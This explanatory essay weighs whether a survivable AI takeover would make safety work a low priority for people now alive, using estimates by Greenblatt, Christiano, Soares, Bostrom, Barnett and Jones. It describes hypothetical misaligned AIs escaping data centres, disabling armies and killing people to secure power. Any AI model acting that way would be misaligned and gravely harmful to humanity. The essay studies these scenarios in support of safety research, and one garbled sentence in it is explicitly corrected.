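# Replies to the claim that a survivable AI takeover makes AI safety a low priority for people alive today

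## What the claim says, and how survivable a takeover might be

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems, pursuing goals their developers did not intend, seize control of the world from people. AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent this and other harms from advanced AI. Some of the field's best-known writers, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect a takeover to kill everyone. Other researchers, several of whom also regard takeover as a serious danger, think AIs in full control might well leave many people alive.

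That milder forecast has an awkward consequence. Everyone alive today will die of ageing, disease or accident, most of them within a few decades, unless medicine changes beyond recognition, and advanced AI is one of the few things that might change it that much. If a person would probably live through even a takeover, then slowing down to prevent one can look like a bad bargain for that person. In steps, the inference goes like this:

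1. If misaligned AIs took over, many or most of the people then alive would probably go on living.
2. Everyone now alive will otherwise die of ageing, disease or accident.
3. Advanced AI could produce medicine that stops most of these deaths, and the sooner it arrives, the more living people it reaches.
4. People now alive therefore risk less from a takeover than talk of extinction suggests, and they lose a great deal from delay.
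5. So they should want AI development to go faster.
6. So AI safety should be a low priority for them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) defends much of steps 2 to 5 with a model of life expectancy. Near the end, Bostrom adds step 1, suggesting that on his assumptions the tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might be as high as 100%, because it would not necessarily kill everyone. Matthew Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) bases step 5 on the medical and economic gains he expects AI to bring to billions of living people.

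### The terms, and two separate conclusions

A *takeover* here means that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, against their developers' intentions and not through deals with people that the AIs go on to honour. For example, AIs would have taken over if they had copied themselves out of a company's data centres, disabled the armed forces that could stop them and run the world economy for their own ends. If a general staged a coup with obedient AIs, that would not count.

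An *aligned AI* reliably does what the people it serves intend and would endorse. An AI that helps a health ministry cut malaria deaths without deceiving the ministry or grabbing power behaves as an aligned AI would. This definition doesn't specify whom the AI serves, so the general's AIs may be aligned with the general.

*Lethality* is the expected share of living people who die because of a takeover. A takeover that has a 25% chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills no one has a lethality of 25%. A takeover that is certain to kill a quarter of humanity has the same lethality, but only the first carries a risk of extinction. A takeover is *survivable* if a large share of the people alive at the time go on living. Those people have *been spared*, meaning that they live at the discretion of AIs that hold all the power.

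The *person-affecting view* counts only benefits and harms to people who already exist. (Philosophers use the name for a wider family of views.) On this view, a cure for ageing in 2035 is better than the same cure in 2060 because it helps people who would otherwise die before 2060. The trillions of people who might live in later millennia don't affect the comparison.

The last term, the *takeover value* v, is what a takeover is worth on average to a person now alive, as a share of what an aligned outcome is worth. When v is 1, the two are equally good. When v is 0, a takeover is as bad as death, and below 0 it is worse. Someone who considers a takeover exactly as good as a coin flip between an aligned outcome and death puts v at 0.5.

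With these terms it becomes easier to see that steps 5 and 6 are different conclusions. Let p be the takeover risk, the probability that launching advanced AI at a given time leads to a takeover. For a person alive at the launch, and measured against a sure aligned outcome, the launch is worth

1 − p(1 − v).

If p is 20% and v is 0.4, that comes to 0.88. Safety work that halved p would raise it to 0.94.

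Step 5 depends on comparing the lives lost during a year of waiting with the benefit of waiting, which is some fall in p multiplied by (1 − v). A person might accept step 5 because waiting adds little safety, and still want every safety measure that causes no delay, such as more researchers, better tests, or tighter security around the most capable systems. Accepting step 6 means dismissing those measures too, which is right only if p is already tiny, safety work hardly lowers p, or v is close to 1.

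Neither Bostrom nor Barnett goes that far. Bostrom often favours a short pause before full deployment, and Barnett would accept a year's delay if it cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points. Bostrom's case for speed also holds in a model where a failed launch kills everyone, so step 5 doesn't require step 1. Step 6 relies on step 1 much more, because survival might raise v.

### Greenblatt's estimate

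In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates how likely step 1 is. He guesses that a takeover kills around 50% of living people in expectation and has around a 25% chance of causing extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, but they are still useful because he breaks his estimate into separate guesses, so a reader can see which one affects the result most.

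He begins with a point on which he and the pessimists agree. AIs that held all the power and had no motive whatever to keep people alive would end up killing everyone, probably as a by-product of industry. An economy of machines that grows as fast as physics allows could boil the oceans with its waste heat, or take the living world apart for energy and raw material. So survival depends on motives, and Greenblatt estimates them in a short chain:

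- He gives about 85% to the AIs having at least a small motivation to keep people alive, whether they care a little themselves or someone else pays them to.
- He gives about 20% to such a small motivation failing to save most people even if it exists. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%, for small motives that are present and sufficient.
- He allows perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motivation, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources, which trims the 20% to about 15%. The AIs might also have no wish for rapid growth.

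After these adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity at about 25%. The total risk is higher because AIs might also kill people to win or keep power, or might actively want to kill people or drastically alter them.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large fraction dies | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | about 30% |
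| Active motives to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% | no figure |
| Killing to win or keep power, provided that expansion does not cause extinction | no figure | 5% | about 25% |

The extinction column adds up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die from all causes, which gives the 50% figure (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5).

His definition of "death" includes changes made to a person without informed consent that the person would consider as bad as dying, or that would turn them into someone extremely different. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. He also includes uploading (scanning a brain and running it as software) if the person did not consent and would not be fine with it on reflection. Some of the people counted as dead in the 50% might therefore still be biologically alive. He adds that his figures leave out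 outcomes as bad as death, or worse, that survivors could face.

Greenblatt's estimates have changed over time. In a 2023 comment, he put the chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover at 50%. He later edited this to about 20%, with a 40% chance that they would kill more than half. After the 2025 notes he became somewhat more pessimistic again, and put the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at about 35%. None of these figures is based on an experiment. The 85% at the top of the chain matters most, and it is also the guess he argues for least. He lists some reasons why AIs might care and says that he ran out of time to discuss them.

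### Would AIs have any reason to spare people?

The argument that a tiny motive would be enough for AIs to spare people rests on how little they would give up by doing so. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs' long-run resources lie in the galaxies that spacecraft could eventually reach, and a civilisation that sets out a month late loses only the few that move out of reach in the meantime. He estimates that the AIs would lose well under one billionth of all the resources they would ever have. Leaving the Earth in decent shape would take a larger share than moving people into shelters, though probably still less than a billionth, and keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth.

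AIs that take over might keep humans alive because they picked up some regard for humans by learning from human writing. They might also do so for the sake of trade. They could one day meet aliens who would give them something in exchange for living humans, or they could take part in what theorists call acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do the other a favour because each can predict that the other will reciprocate.

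Greenblatt lists ways a small motive to spare people could fail. The AIs might be impatient and value a month now far more than a billionth of the distant future. Several AIs might be racing each other, so any that held back for the sake of humans would lose a large part of its own share. Or sparing people might take very few resources but be such a minor priority that nobody gets round to it, as often happens in human organisations.

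The word "small" is a problem because a billionth of the reachable universe may still be an entire galaxy. An AI that values everything on one scale would weigh eight billion people against a galaxy's worth of whatever it likes best, and a mild preference for people would never be enough to save them. Greenblatt replies that he means a different sort of caring, a willingness to give up a tiny share of what one has, however large the whole is. Humans do seem to care in this way, since even people with quite utilitarian views would probably not wipe out an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy. Whether trained AIs would too is a guess, because the AIs in question do not exist yet.

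A commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepted the reasoning but put the chance that AIs would care even a little about humans at no more than 10 to 15%. That estimate included about 1% for preferences left over from training, 1% for trade with humans in other branches of history, and 5 to 10% for dealings with aliens. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15% means the first two links of his chain together give 12% instead of 70%. Industrial growth alone would then kill most people in most takeovers. The commenter gave training a low figure because developers would have to get a great deal of alignment right to give an AI real concern for actual humans that survives as the AI grows more capable, and in that case there would probably have been no takeover. Takeovers would therefore mostly come from AIs whose training went badly wrong.

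Soares (2023), *But why would the AI kill us?*, similarly argues that an indifferent AI would destroy all life on Earth. It would have a use for the energy in the biosphere, and even if it ignored the biosphere, it would have a use for the sun's output, without which the planet would freeze. It would also have a reason to get rid of humans, who had just built one superintelligence and could build a rival. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about humans, in a way that lasts, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. An AI that did care a little about "something kinda like humans" might satisfy that preference with an improved copy, which he does not count as survival, much as people who set out to preserve nature might end up redesigning it to suit their own taste. He allows that humanity might get a small future in something like an alien zoo, and says he is not arguing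 against that with high confidence.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, replied under Soares's post that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that the probability was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He estimates that sparing people would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the AIs' resources, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, including respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He thinks a strong AI civilisation could guard against human rebellion with less than a trillionth of its resources, which weakens the argument from rival superintelligences. He could see lowering his probability that AIs would care a little about people to 50%, "but not 10%", because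 preferences form in messy ways and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that rules such care out.

On this point neither camp has much beyond intuition. The commenter's selection argument seems to me-free inspection the better reason

*(Correction: the last sentence above broke off garbled. The paragraph that begins "On this point" should read as follows, and the section continues from there.)*

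Both sides rely mostly on intuition here. The commenter's selection argument is a good reason to go below 85%, but it does not clearly justify going as low as 15%. It barely addresses trade, and an AI could fail badly at the goals its developers cared about while keeping some ordinary decency from its training.

An AI might also kill people to gain or secure power, even if sparing them would take very few of its resources. Greenblatt acknowledges that an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for human lives would not give up a real chance of winning. Weaker AIs are more dangerous in this respect, because they would find it harder to secure a takeover without removing the people who might resist. Greenblatt thinks AIs seeking power could kill most people or almost nobody, and that they might even gain by restraint for a while if they needed human allies. In 2023, Christiano considered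 war between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a few days' head start can decide a war between two AIs, even though it is worth nothing to AIs as a group.

### Estimates from 2026

The two sides still disagree despite newer estimates. In the discussion of Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill put the chance that the human species continues past 2100, if AI disempowers humanity, above 50% and maybe at 80% or more. His reasoning is again that keeping humans alive would take few of an AI's resources. But his estimate is for the species, which could continue with only a few thousand people in a reserve. He also thinks that in most such scenarios people feel fairly content with losing power, which suggests a gentler event than a violent seizure. His estimate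 is therefore weak support for step 1, which concerns the billions of people now alive.

Another participant, Linch, found death rates under 5% or over 95% more plausible than anything like 35%. Levin argues the same against Greenblatt in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*. Levin argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and that either they would win early or the AIs would exterminate them to end the threat. Hospitals, power grids and armies limit losses until they fail, and after that losses have no obvious limit. Levin gives 29% to extinction or a tiny remnant, 8% to a death toll between 1% and 99%, and 63% to a toll below 1%, and calculates a lethality of about 89% given a takeover. That figure is correct only if none of the 63% involves a takeover. Any bloodless takeover would belong in that group and lower the 89%.

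Christiano returned to the subject in September 2026, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he expects that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) brought this warning to a wider audience. Christiano puts the overall risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three. These figures are relevant to p, but he gives no new estimate of lethality.

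Lethality matters to the inference because v cannot exceed the share of people who survive, unless survivors fare better under the AIs that took over than they would under aligned AI. That share is 0.5 on Greenblatt's estimate and about 0.1 on Levin's. Greenblatt thinks that a change from 90% to 25% in expected deaths should not alter what people do on typical worldviews, partly because misaligned AIs would control the long-run future either way. That reason doesn't apply for someone who counts only people alive today, and for them the same change raises the limit on v from 0.1 to 0.75.

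A survivable takeover could still be the deadliest event in history. Even excluding every case of extinction, Greenblatt's figures imply that about 35% of people would die on average, or 2.8 billion in a world of eight billion.

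## The case for speed if most people would survive

Lethality sets an upper limit on v, but deciding whether to launch superintelligence also requires knowing the minimum v that would make the launch worthwhile. For people who will otherwise die within a few decades, that minimum can be surprisingly low. Bostrom's paper contains the fullest calculation, but he assumes that a failed launch kills everyone, so the calculation has to be adapted for a takeover with survivors.

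### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom rejects the comparison some writers make between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. People can stay safe from roulette by not playing, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could also say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

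Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without an operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a daily risk of death that is small but growing. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of death on the operating table, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health. Besides the danger of the operation, the patient has to consider how long they would live without it, how much they would gain from it, how willing they are to gamble, and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon become available. He thinks each of these has a counterpart in the decision to launch superintelligence.

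Unlike a patient choosing surgery for themselves, whoever launches the AI would be deciding for eight billion people, including those who would have refused. Bostrom's main calculations use an average for the whole population, and he acknowledges that the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy.

### Forty years against 1,400

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. In the model, people live another 40 years on average if superintelligence is never launched, and another 1,400 if the launch succeeds.

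Bostrom gets 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73, and rounding the result. This is probably a slight underestimate, because people who have reached 30 have already survived childhood and so will live past 73 on average. Using 45 instead of 40 would change the model's result by less than half a percentage point.

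The figure of 1,400 comes from the death rate of healthy young adults. In developed countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying in a given year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would develop rejuvenation medicine that permanently keeps everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%. At a constant risk, life expectancy is 1 divided by the annual risk, and 1/0.0007 is a little over 1,400 years. About 7% of people would die within the first century and half within about 970 years, while a few would live for more than 5,000.

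Bostrom calls this estimate conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents, infections and suicides, and because people who became software with backup copies could live far longer. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) gave a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years and called the estimate theoretical. That is fair, because the figure is what life expectancy would be if ageing stopped and other dangers stayed as they are for a healthy young adult, not a forecast based on any existing treatment.

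Now suppose that an immediate launch has a probability x of killing everyone. The average person then expects (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, and launching gives them a longer expected life than never launching if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97.1%. Even someone who thought superintelligence had a 95% chance of killing everyone would expect 70 more years with a launch and 40 without one.

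Age makes little difference to this comparison. The cutoff is 95.7% for a 20-year-old with 60 years left and 99.4% for an 80-year-old with eight years left. Both have so much to gain from a successful launch that the years they already expect to live barely affect the result.

### When some people survive a takeover

The 97% figure is a limit on the probability of extinction. Bostrom remarks that a probability of misalignment of up to 100% might be tolerable, but this relies on people surviving. He cites Greenblatt's notes and Christiano's comments, among others, in support. He adds in a footnote that the probability of doom could more generally mean the expected fraction of the population that dies.

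He leaves the remark at one sentence, but v makes it easy to extend the model. For the moment, let v measure years of life only, so that a takeover after which the average person lives another 140 years has a v of 0.1. (The average includes people who die at once.) The earlier formula for the value of a launch, multiplied by 1,400 years, then gives the average person's remaining life, so launching beats never launching if

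1,400 × (1 − p(1 − v)) > 40.

If v is 0, this reduces to Bostrom's original inequality, with its cutoff of 97.1%. If a takeover is certain, p is 1 and the left side becomes 1,400 × v, so launching beats never launching if v is above 40/1,400, or about 2.9%. Above that level, launching is better at any takeover risk. Greenblatt's estimate of lethality allows v to be as high as 0.5 and Levin's allows about 0.1, both well above 2.9%.

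Whether v comes near those limits depends on what happens to the survivors. Suppose a takeover is certain and kills half the population.

- If the AIs leave the survivors with ordinary lives of 40 more years, the average person gets 20 years. That makes v about 1.4%, and never launching is better.
- If the AIs give the survivors full life extension, the average person gets 700 years. That makes v 0.5, and launching is better by a wide margin.

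The same number of people die in both cases, and only the medicine differs. If survivors live only as long as they would have anyway, a certain takeover can't beat never launching, even if it kills just one person, because the average remaining lifespan can't rise above 40 years. So the likelihood of survivors, which is the reason Bostrom gives for his 100% figure, isn't enough to support it. The AIs that took power would also have to lengthen the survivors' lives enough to make up for the years the dead lost.

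The length of life needed to break even is 40 divided by the share of people who survive:

| Lethality | Years each survivor must live, on average, to match never launching |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40 |
| 25% | 53 |
| 50% (Greenblatt) | 80 |
| 75% | 160 |
| 89% (Levin) | about 360 |

If a takeover were as lethal as Greenblatt estimates, it would be enough for medicine to double people's remaining years, far short of 1,400 years. At Levin's estimate, survivors would need centuries of life.

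Most people could survive an AI takeover without living for centuries, because the AIs might not treat ageing in the people they spared. An AI that wanted the particular people now alive to go on living would have a reason to treat it, and doing so would probably take a negligible share of its resources. But an AI that only wanted there to be some humans could let each generation grow old and be replaced by its children, as zoos do with their animals. Greenblatt's and Christiano's arguments for survival are mainly about how little it would take to keep humans around, and they apply to either kind of AI. They therefore give little reason to expect that most survivors would live for centuries, and the 100% figure depends on there being at least some chance of that.

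Whether survivors get life-extending medicine matters much less when a takeover isn't certain, because most of the value of launching then comes from the chance that the AI is aligned. If a takeover would kill half the population and leave the rest to live ordinary lives, launching is still better than never launching as long as the risk of takeover is below 98.6%. That cutoff is only 1.5 percentage points higher than it would be if a takeover killed everyone.

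In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 97% of people, which becomes uncomfortable once there are survivors. One reader of Bostrom's paper asked what people would think of killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, so the deal passes the model's test, but most people would find it monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level. He added that killing people by lottery might differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences were the same, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The objection doesn't matter to a person who asks only about their own expected lifespan, but it matters a great deal to anyone who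 wants to base a policy for everybody on that calculation.

Bostrom is also more cautious about policy than a summary of his paper might suggest. He writes in the paper that its analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy, and he told readers that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, only as one part of a more plausible position. Futurism's *Matrix Math*, which reports on an interview he gave to Wired, presents the paper as arguing that advanced AI may well wipe out humankind and is worth the risk anyway. In that interview, he called himself "a fretful optimist".

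### Discounting and other assumptions

The calculations so far treat every year of life as equally valuable, whenever it comes and however many came before it. They also assume that medicine makes no progress without superintelligence. The next table shows how changing these assumptions affects the cutoffs. The first three rows use scenarios from Bostrom's tables, and the others apply the same inequality to different inputs.

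| Assumption | Highest tolerable chance that everyone dies | Lowest v at which a certain takeover matches never launching |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years without superintelligence, 1,400 with it | 97.1% | 0.029 |
| The same, and life after a successful launch is twice as good | 98.6% | 0.014 |
| 40 years without superintelligence, only 60 with it | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| 100 years without superintelligence, 1,400 with it | 92.9% | 0.07 |
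| 40 and 1,400 years, with each extra year worth a little less than the one before | about 93% | 0.07 |
| 40 and 1,400 years, with a 3% discount rate | about 44% | 0.56 |
| The same discount rate, and life after a successful launch is twice as good | about 72% | 0.28 |

In the third row, superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves harder to stop than other diseases are to cure. A takeover that was certain to happen would then have to be worth two-thirds as much as an aligned outcome. If a takeover killed as large a share of people as Greenblatt estimates, that would be impossible unless survivors lived longer under the AIs that took over than under aligned ones.

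The fifth row reflects ordinary caution. Someone who valued all years equally would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately if offered a small bonus for playing, but few people would. Bostrom models this caution with a curve from health economics, on which a 1,400-year life is worth about 14 ordinary 40-year lives instead of 35. That is still a large gain, so the cutoff falls only slightly.

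Discounting weakens the case for speed far more. At a 3% discount rate, which Bostrom calls medium, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. The rate reflects pure impatience, since the model accounts separately for the chance of dying first. The remaining 40 years are then worth about 18 years lived today, and the 1,400-year life about 33, so extreme longevity less than doubles the value of a life. This agrees with Bostrom's table for a 3% rate and no safety progress, in which it is best to launch at once when the risk is 20% and never to launch when it is 50%.

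At this discount rate, the generous version of the takeover is also worse than never launching. If half of humanity dies and the other half lives for 1,400 years, the takeover is worth an average of about 16 discounted years per person, compared with 18 for never launching. The takeover becomes the better option again if life after it is twice as good as life now. But that assumes people living at the discretion of misaligned AIs would be much happier than they are today, as well as much longer-lived.

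The case for speed therefore looks much stronger to people who care about their own distant future as much as their near future. They will find Bostrom's arithmetic hard to reject, but people who strongly prefer the next few decades have much less reason to risk them.

### Barnett's argument from low risk

Barnett also defends speed for the sake of people now alive, but he doesn't ask them to accept a high risk of dying. In 2025, he argued that the usual case for delaying AI depends on valuing humanity as a species above its individual members, a bit like valuing a nation above its residents, as a nationalist does. Delay might help the species last longer, but many people alive today would die waiting for better medicine.

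In his 2026 essay, Barnett also compares AI with an asteroid. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a planet where civilisation never arose again, whereas AIs that killed everyone would presumably build a civilisation of their own. He still regards the second outcome as an absolute disaster for the eight billion people who would die. He argues that their deaths should be weighed against the lives AI could save, without adding trillions of possible future people to one side.

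Nearly every story in which AI causes extinction assumes that the AI is extraordinarily capable. Yudkowsky, for example, has described AIs that quickly develop molecular machines as sophisticated as living cells. Barnett argues that such a technology could also cure ageing. He doubts that building only specialised medical AI would bring that benefit without the danger. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction, that did not exist yet. In his view, the general-purpose AIs that worry people most are also the ones that could build everything a medical revolution needs.

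This is a good argument that anyone who takes extinction seriously should also take large medical benefits seriously. It supports the model's figure of 1,400 years but gives much less support to a high v, because an AI that can cure ageing may not want to do it for people it has just overpowered.

Barnett's case for speed doesn't depend on a high v, though, because he thinks p is low. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer mainly because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He thinks AI is following the same path because models have become better at doing what users want, and he sees no evidence that their good behaviour is an act. In 2025, he noted that a typical 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, and said this was close to his estimate of his own chance of being killed by AI over the next 20 years.

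A weakness of the comparison with earlier technologies is that people would not control the next AI after a successful takeover. Engineers learned from plane crashes because they still controlled the next plane. Good behaviour in everyday use is evidence that an AI is safe, but it is weaker evidence of what the AI would do if it could seize power, because everyday use has not given it that opportunity.

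Barnett accepts that his case depends largely on the risk being low. He wrote in 2025 that delay would be rational for someone who put the chance of extinction very high, such as above 50%, and that speed seems the more sensible personal choice below about 15%. He also objects morally to AIs taking power suddenly by force or against the law. He hopes for a gradual, voluntary transfer of power through legal rights and trade, which would not count as a takeover in the sense used here. So he can't be cited to support the view that a takeover is tolerable if most people survive it.

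### Jones on growth and longer lives

Besides better medicine, Barnett expects AI to bring much greater prosperity. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studied how much risk of death such prosperity is worth. A journal of the American Economic Association published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. In his model, AI raises annual consumption growth from 2% to 10%, but launching it carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Jones calculates the highest risk at which launching still increases total welfare.

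The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. When γ is 2 or more, welfare has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth would add little to an already comfortable life. Jones also considers AI that cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

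| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption only | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, longer life raises the tolerable risk about sixfold, while going from rapid growth to infinite consumption raises it by about two percentage points. Jones explains that extinction and ordinary mortality are "in the same units" because both take away years of life, so a fall in one can directly offset a rise in the other. More money can't offset the risk in this way for people who are already well off. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. Comfortable people therefore have a lot to lose from a gamble on getting richer, though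 poorer people have more reason to take it.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result for a risk that builds up as the economy grows. When γ is above 1, very little risk of extinction is tolerable, no matter how fast AI makes the economy grow. Anyone who accepts a γ of 2 or 3 should therefore put little weight on the economic benefits Barnett describes and judge the case for speed mostly on the medical ones.

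Jones's cutoffs of 25% to 30% are far lower than Bostrom's 97%, mostly because their inputs differ. Jones assumes that life expectancy only doubles, and he discounts the future at an effective rate of 1% a year. With Bostrom's change in mortality and that 1% rate, longer life alone makes a risk of about 69% tolerable.

Jones says he isn't trying to settle whether society should shut AI down. His model counts the welfare of people born later, so it doesn't strictly follow the person-affecting view. It also leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. In a simpler version with γ at 1, an extinction risk of 1% a year justifies running the AI for 40 years, with a cumulative one-in-three chance of extinction, while a risk of 2% a year means not using it at all. Jones calls both yearly risks "completely made up". If such a small change in an invented number can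 reverse the answer, the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for recommending a level of risk.

### Launching now compared with never

Bostrom's 97% and Jones's cutoffs both come from comparing a launch with no launch at all, which is the comparison most favourable to speed. If superintelligence never arrives, and nothing else extends life, everyone now living dies at the usual ages. The entire difference between 40 years and 1,400 then counts as a benefit of launching immediately, even though a launch next year would secure nearly all of it. In Bostrom's model with no takeover risk, launching today adds 1,360 years to the average life compared with never launching, but only about 34 compared with launching a year from now.

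Bostrom acknowledges that the choice between now and never is a simplification, and he also models cases in which the launch can wait while safety improves. A launch can pass the go/no-go test and still be far too early. In a made-up example, the takeover risk is 90% today, v is 0, and five years of safety work would cut the risk to 45%. Launching today would give the average person 140 more years of life, compared with 40 without a launch. Waiting five years would give them about 680, even after subtracting the people who die in the meantime.

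A survivable takeover narrows that gap, because a failed launch then destroys less. If v is 0.5 in the same example, launching today gives the average person 770 years and waiting gives about 960, so waiting is still better. If v is 0.9, launching today gives about 1,270 years and waiting gives about 1,180, so launching today is better. For v to be that high, nearly everyone would have to survive the takeover and receive almost everything an aligned AI would have given them.

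## Why an aligned AI is worth more to the living than being spared

Step 4 of the inference compares a takeover with the deaths that people now alive face anyway, so a takeover can seem to pose little threat to someone who expects to die at 80 and whom misaligned AIs would probably let live. But if safety research works, the result is the same advanced AI doing what people intend, not a world without AI. A survivable takeover should therefore be judged by how much a living person would lose by getting it instead of an aligned AI.

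The same reasoning applies to Bostrom's heart patient. If people usually survived a botched bypass but were left disabled, the patient would have less reason to fear the operation but would still have reason to care how good the surgeon was.

### Five outcomes for one person

The table uses Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years. The last two columns repeat the comparison for someone who discounts the future at 3% a year.

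| Outcome for one person | Years of life | Share of the aligned outcome | Discounted years | Share of the aligned outcome, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 1,400 | 1 | 33 | 1 |
| Spared, with full life extension | 1,400 | 1 | 33 | 1 |
| No advanced AI | 40 | 0.03 | 18 | 0.56 |
| Spared, without life extension | 40 | 0.03 | 18 | 0.56 |
| Death in the takeover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the mathematician Olle Häggström, who calls the push for faster AI abhorrent in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), agrees that the prospects for radical life extension look excellent if someone builds an aligned superintelligence.

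A person who survives a takeover and dies of old age loses no years compared with a world without AI, but loses 1,360 years compared with a world with an aligned AI. That is almost as many as someone who dies on the first day loses. Both people would have died anyway without AI, but measuring their loss only against that world leaves out nearly all of it.

The first two rows tie only because the table counts just years of life. An aligned AI would also help people do what they want with those years, whereas survivors of a takeover would get whatever the AIs chose to provide. Greenblatt notes that AIs with a very small motive to spare people might give them only a shelter on a ruined Earth. Few people would choose a thousand years there over a thousand years on a living planet.

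Survivors would also have lost people. If a takeover killed half of humanity and deaths fell at random, a survivor with a partner and two children would have a one in eight chance that all three were still alive.

A survivable takeover looks less bad to people who discount the future. If it killed nobody and left everyone to age as they do now, v would be 0.03 for someone who cares equally about all future years and 0.56 for someone with a 3% discount rate, who puts little value on the centuries they would miss.

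Some people don't want to live for centuries. Häggström suspects that the average person would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. For such a person, an aligned AI is worth far less than the table suggests, and safety work matters mostly because it lowers their chance of an early death. They also have little reason to want AI sooner, so for them the inference fails at its third step, before its conclusion about safety.

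### What one percentage point is worth

Suppose that the launch date is fixed and the only thing anyone can change is the takeover risk p. The average living person can then expect 1,400 × (1 − p(1 − v)) years, so cutting p by one percentage point adds

14 × (1 − v) years.

That is 14 years per person if v is 0, 7 years if v is 0.5 and 1.4 years if v is 0.9. The starting level of p makes no difference, so going from 90% to 89% adds as much as going from 2% to 1%.

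The value v is the share of people who survive, multiplied by how well the average survivor does compared with life under an aligned AI. So if half of people die, v can exceed 0.5 only if the survivors do better than they would under an aligned AI. The definition of an aligned AI mostly rules this out, at least for the people the AI serves, because it would help them get any better way of living that they would endorse on learning about it.

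The next table gives the years that one percentage point adds for different combinations of the two factors.

| Lethality | Survivors do as well as under aligned AI | Survivors do half as well | Survivors get 40 ordinary years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7 | 13.6 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 7.7 | 13.6 |
| 50% (Greenblatt) | 7 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| 89% (Levin) | 12.5 | 13.2 | 14.0 |

Safety work loses most of its value only near the top of the first column, where nearly everyone survives and the AIs treat them about as well as an aligned AI would. Survival alone reduces that value very little. In the last column, cutting lethality from 89% to zero lowers the value of a percentage point by less than half a year.

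Even if v is 0.9, an extra 1.4 years for each of eight billion people adds up to about 11 billion years of life, roughly the total that 280 million people have left today. The gain is smaller for people who value later years less. At a 3% discount rate, one percentage point is worth about four months per person if v is 0, two months if v is 0.5 and 12 days if v is 0.9.

Economists have put a price on similar reductions in risk without assuming such long lives. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how much risk the money removes. His full model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases he considers, even with no weight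 on future generations.

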